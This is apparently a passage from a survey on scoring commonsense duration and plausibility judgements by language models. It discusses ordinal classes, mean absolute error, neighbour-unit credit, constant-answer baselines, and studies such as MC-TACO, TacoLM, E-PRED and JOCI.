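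Models do seem to lack that skill. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compared how people and models judged commonsense statements. People were split almost evenly on many statements, while most models assigned nearly all their probability to one answer.

However, Cheng and colleagues' automatic scoring has trouble with durations. It represents each answer as the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. "90 minutes" and "90 hours" share a number and have related units, so the program may well rate them as more similar than "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours".

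## Durations and plausibility as ordered classes

A grading program that places durations on a scale can't rate "90 minutes" as closer to "90 hours" than to "1.5 hours". The simplest scale is a list of units: seconds, minutes, hours, days, weeks, months and years. In ordinal classification, a model assigns each item to one of several ordered classes, and a near miss counts as a smaller error than a far one. Frequencies fit the same list, because something that happens four times a week happens every 1.75 days on average, so it belongs in the class "days".

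In this format, a model gives one estimate for each event, and that estimate determines which answers it should accept. If it estimates that the speech in MC-TACO's chairman question lasts about 45 minutes, it should accept "30 minutes" and "1 hour" and reject "twenty seconds". MC-TACO's separate yes-or-no judgements don't require this consistency.

### Equal accuracy, different distances

Suppose two models classify five events, and a third simply answers "days" every time.

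| Event | Right class | Model A | Model B | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes | Days |
| Watching a film | Hours | Hours | Hours | Days |
| A short holiday | Days | Weeks | Seconds | Days |
| Redecorating a house | Weeks | Months | Seconds | Days |
| Earning a degree | Years | Months | Minutes | Days |

Models A and B both get two of the five right, but A's errors are much smaller. To measure this, number the classes from 1 (seconds) to 7 (years). Then:

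mean absolute error = (sum of |predicted class − right class|) ÷ number of items

Accuracy within one class is the share of items for which the difference is 0 or 1.

| | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | Within one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 0.6 | 100% |
| Model B | 40% | 2.4 | 40% |
| Always "days" | 20% | 1.4 | 60% |

Model B predicts two durations exactly, but the constant answer scores better on both ordered measures. These measures also treat every step from one unit to the next as equal, although a minute is 60 seconds and a month is only about four weeks. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the logarithms of the durations in seconds.

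### Credit for neighbouring units

In *Modeling and Learning Vague Event Durations for Temporal Reasoning*, Pan, Mulkar-Mehta and Hobbs (2007) used a logarithmic scale for durations because the difference between 1 second and 20 seconds is important, but adding 20 seconds to a year changes nothing. Their annotators gave a lower and an upper bound for each of 2,288 events in 58 news articles, aiming to cover 80% of the possibilities. The researchers treated each range as a bell curve and measured agreement between annotators by how much their curves overlapped. For example, "10 to 30 minutes" and "10 minutes to 2 hours" overlap by 51%.

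The most common ranges had an upper bound about 12 times the lower one. That is wider than the step from days to weeks or from weeks to months, so people with similar ideas of a duration can easily choose different units. *Annotating and Learning Event Durations in Text* (Pan, Mulkar-Mehta and Hobbs, 2011) gives the example of "30 minutes to 1 hour" and "35 minutes to 2 hours". The two ranges overlap by 53%, but the middle of the first is 42 minutes and that of the second is 65 minutes, so the first belongs to "minutes" and the second to "hours".

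Annotators chose the same unit only 44.4% of the time. Pan and colleagues therefore also counted a neighbouring unit as a match, which raised agreement to 79.8%. They report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76, but they seem to have used the wrong chance level. The paper gives 14%, which is how often two people choosing at random among seven units would pick the same one. Counting neighbouring units as matches raises chance agreement to 39% (19 of 49 combinations), and correcting for that gives a kappa of 0.67.

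The lenient rule also raises the scores of models that ignore the event. Always answering "months" scored 51.5%, because the rule also accepts that answer when the correct one is weeks or years. The best trained classifier scored 67.9%.

In *Using Query Patterns to Learn the Duration of Events* (2011), Gusev, Chambers and colleagues estimated durations without labelled examples by counting web search results for phrases such as "ran for" followed by a number of minutes, hours or years. Since "for years" is common after many verbs, they divided each count by the number of results for the same phrase without the verb. They also asked crowd workers to guess the unit, and scored all the answers by the neighbour rule.

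| Method | Main test set | *Wall Street Journal* articles |
|---|---|---|
| Always "months" | 59.2% | 52.4% |
| Trained classifier | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Web counts | 66.5% | 68.7% |
| People, event word only | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| People, with subject and object | 56.7% | 59.9% |

People who saw only a word such as "allocated" scored much lower than a baseline that always gives the same answer. They presumably know how long things take, but they couldn't see the article and didn't know that most events in the data last weeks or longer. A score of 60% on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model knows anything about durations.

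The web method also defaulted to the constant answer, "months", unless all three of its search phrases returned a suitable number of results, which happened for only 26% of events in the training set. If the test set is similar, the method gave its default answer about three quarters of the time, and its lead over the constant came from the remaining events.

The method also chose units in a way that suited the scoring. It added each unit's share of the results to the shares of the units on either side and picked the unit with the highest total. If the shares are 40% for seconds, 10% for minutes, 30% for hours and 20% for days, the totals are 50, 80, 60 and 50. The method therefore answers "minutes", which is the best answer under the neighbour rule but a poor estimate of the duration, because it is the least likely of the four units.

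Neighbouring units can also be a problem when software writes distractors. *AcTED* (2024), which generates questions about typical durations, uses wrong answers two units away from the correct one because the adjacent unit is often correct too.

### TacoLM and neighbouring units in training

Ordinary training treats every wrong class as equally wrong. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (Zhou, Ning and colleagues, 2020) presents TacoLM, a version of BERT trained on 4.3 million news sentences containing time expressions. Its training uses nine units of time, from seconds to centuries, and gives the wrong ones partial credit according to a bell curve centred on the right one. If "days" is right, "weeks" gets 89% as much weight as "days", "hours" gets 73% and "seconds" gets 2%.

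The published formula then applies a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. The scores are so small that the softmax would make the shares nearly equal, at about 12% for "days" and 11% for "seconds", so the program may not have followed the published formula.

Zhou and colleagues measured mean absolute error, in classes, on two sets of events. One set came from news articles and the other from UDS-Time, a collection also used for the temporal inference datasets.

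| Model | News | UDS-Time |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.33 | 1.77 |
| BERT trained on the same sentences | 1.21 | 2.06 |
| TacoLM | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| TacoLM without credit for neighbours | 0.77 | 1.50 |

TacoLM clearly beats BERT on the news events, but the credit for neighbouring units contributes almost nothing to that advantage. Removing either the correction for rare units or the surrounding sentences from its input hurt performance more, raising the error on news to 0.84.

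The table doesn't include a baseline that always gives the same answer. If all nine units were equally common, always answering "weeks" would give an error of 20/9, or about 2.2. The news events were roughly balanced before an annotator removed those whose duration couldn't be judged by common sense, so even BERT probably beats that baseline there. UDS-Time is less balanced, and the baseline might come much closer to TacoLM's error of 1.49.

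The gains barely carried over to MC-TACO. TacoLM raised BERT's exact match from 33.4% to 34.6% on duration and from 43.3% to 45.1% on frequency.

### Predicting a number of seconds

Yang, Du and colleagues (2020) compared classification with regression in *Improving Event Duration Prediction via Time-aware Pre-training*. They trained two versions of BERT on news sentences with the duration hidden. R-PRED classifies the duration by its unit, and E-PRED uses regression to predict the natural logarithm of the duration in seconds.

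To answer MC-TACO's duration questions, R-PRED accepts candidates in its predicted unit or a neighbouring one. E-PRED accepts candidates within 3.0 of its estimate on the logarithmic scale, or from a twentieth of the estimate to 20 times as long. The researchers chose that range because it worked best on the development data.

| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, judging each candidate | 52.0 | 30.3 |
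| TacoLM | 57.6 | 33.5 |
| R-PRED | 55.4 | 25.5 |
| E-PRED | 63.6 | 39.7 |
| E-PRED without the news sentences | 45.3 | 25.5 |

Yang and colleagues cite the adjustable range as one of the main reasons E-PRED outperformed R-PRED. Regression doesn't help by itself, since E-PRED did worse than ordinary BERT when it wasn't trained on the news sentences.

E-PRED's verdicts can't contradict each other, because they all come from one number, but it still fails 60% of the questions. The fixed range causes some of these failures. With a sensible estimate of 45 minutes for the chairman's speech, E-PRED would accept anything from about 2 minutes to 15 hours, including the wrong answer "9 hours". With an estimate of 20 minutes, it would judge every candidate answer to that question correctly.

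*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023), which predicts how long facts stay true, reports that always guessing the average duration also does surprisingly well, scoring 23.8% exact match on MC-TACO. If that score and R-PRED's come from the same duration questions, R-PRED is less than two points better than a constant guess that ignores the question.

The same study found that common sense mostly helps distinguish durations of different orders of magnitude, such as seconds and years. Choosing between one year and two usually requires looking up a fact. Broad classes therefore suit commonsense questions, while a finer scale would partly test factual knowledge.

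### What converting text to numbers hides

Converting durations to numbers prevents a test from measuring whether a model treats different wordings of the same duration as equivalent. For example, "90 minutes" and "1.5 hours" both become 5,400 seconds.

But when a question tests both abilities at once, a wrong answer could come from poor arithmetic or from not knowing how long a film lasts. Researchers could measure both by scoring the estimates in classes and separately asking the model to compare differently worded durations.

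CoTAK, a dataset that Lynden and colleagues published in 2023, sorts instructions from WikiHow into classes by roughly how long each action takes and how long its effects last. According to kamelliao's *CoTAK Dataset*, a copy on Hugging Face, actions that take seconds or minutes also have a numerical duration. A model's accuracy on the classes wouldn't show whether its errors were near misses, so researchers who use CoTAK should also report the mean absolute error. They should include the score from always giving the same answer, too.

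### A five-point scale for plausibility

Plausibility can also be divided into ordered classes. In *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, Zhang, Duh and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate how likely a statement was to be true during or shortly after the situation in a given sentence, on a five-point scale from "impossible" (1) to "very likely" (5).

| Class | Situation | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Sam bought a new clock | The clock runs |
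| Likely | Dave found an axe in his garage | A car is parked in the garage |
| Plausible | A teammate accidentally shot Tom in the army | The teammate dies |
| Technically possible | Two friends were in a heated game of checkers | A person shoots the checkers |
| Impossible | Friends decided to swim in the ocean | The ocean is carbonated |

Plausibility differs from a model's confidence. If somebody flips a coin, a model should be completely confident that heads is "plausible", although it can't be confident that the coin will land heads.

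The JOCI dataset has 39,093 pairs, each with the median label of three crowd workers. Most of the statements were generated by software, because people asked to invent them tend to produce a narrow range.

The lowest plausibility class may combine impossible events with inconceivable ones. *Shades of Zero* (2025) tested whether the two differ only in how unlikely people think they are. It had people rate events such as baking a cake inside a sigh on a slider from 0 to 100. If people rate both kinds equally low, a likelihood scale cannot separate them.

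### Official answers that people rate lower

Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, used the five-point scale to check existing benchmarks. Five people rated each option for 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA. Each person rated at most one option per question, so raters couldn't compare options.

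In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the official answer wasn't the option with the highest average rating. One question asks how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the official answer.

Some of these mismatches are probably noise. Judging from the published averages, the official answer trailed the top option by only about half a point in these questions. One of the five raters gave "relieved" a 2, and a 5 from that rater would have tied it with "proud". When other annotators saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the official answer in over 87% of questions. Still, the researchers found ambiguity or poorly fitting options in most of the mismatched questions, but few problems in a comparison group.

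The table shows how often people and models chose the official answer when they saw all the options.

| | Social IQa, mismatched | Social IQa, others | CommonsenseQA, mismatched | CommonsenseQA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Human | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |

Leaving out the mismatched questions raises GPT-4's score by about eight points on each benchmark. Palta and colleagues write that models lose more than people on these questions, but on average that is true only for Social IQa. On CommonsenseQA, the models lose 19 points and people lose 22.

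A model may disagree with the official answer here because it chose the more plausible option, and one that agrees unusually often may have learned the habits of the benchmark's writers. Yi 9B, a small open model, matched more of these official answers than people did on both benchmarks, but each group had only 26 or 27 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Constant answers and word overlap

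JOCI's results show why one ordered measure isn't enough. The researchers trained one model that uses the order of the classes and a set of classifiers that ignore it. They scored both by mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, and by rank correlation, which is 1 if a model ranks the statements exactly as people do and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table covers the dataset's human-written statements from SNLI.

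| Method | Mean squared error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered model | 1.96 | 0.40 |
| Unordered classifiers | 3.80 | 0.30 |
| Always the average class | 2.39 | 0 |
| Always the most common class | 5.56 | 0 |

The average class is "plausible", the middle of the scale. Always choosing it gives a much lower squared error than the unordered classifiers do, even though their predictions carry some information about which statements are more likely. On machine-written statements, the ordered model's error was only slightly lower than that of always choosing "plausible" (2.74 against 2.89).

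The best constant prediction depends on the measure. The most common class maximises accuracy, the median class minimises mean absolute error, and the mean minimises squared error. If predictions one class away also count as correct, the best constant is the class that covers the most items together with its neighbours, such as "months" in the news data. Comparing a model only with the most common class can make a poor squared error look good, as with JOCI's 5.56.

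Researchers can also average scores over classes instead of items, so that common classes don't dominate. With seven classes, a constant answer could then score at most 3/7, or 43%, when answers one class away count as correct. Another option is to ask which of two statements is more plausible, as *Learning to Rank for Plausible Plausibility* (2019) does with JOCI's labels. A constant rating can't choose between them, but the comparison doesn't measure how far apart they are in plausibility.

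None of these changes removes artefacts from the text. The ordered model's inputs included the number of words that the sentence and statement shared, and how similar their word vectors were. Without these inputs, its rank correlation on the human-written statements fell from 0.40 to 0.16, and its squared error rose to 2.31, close to the constant's 2.39. Most of its apparent ability to judge the plausibility of those statements therefore came from matching words. On the machine-written statements, the correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.20.

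Detecting this kind of shortcut still requires partial inputs or contrast sets, but ordered classes allow a more precise contrast test. Zhou and colleagues compare a doctor who is "taking a vacation" with one who is "taking a walk outside". Replacing the vacation with the walk should lower a model's estimate from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A model that relies only on the verb "taking", or that always gives the same answer, would not change its estimate.
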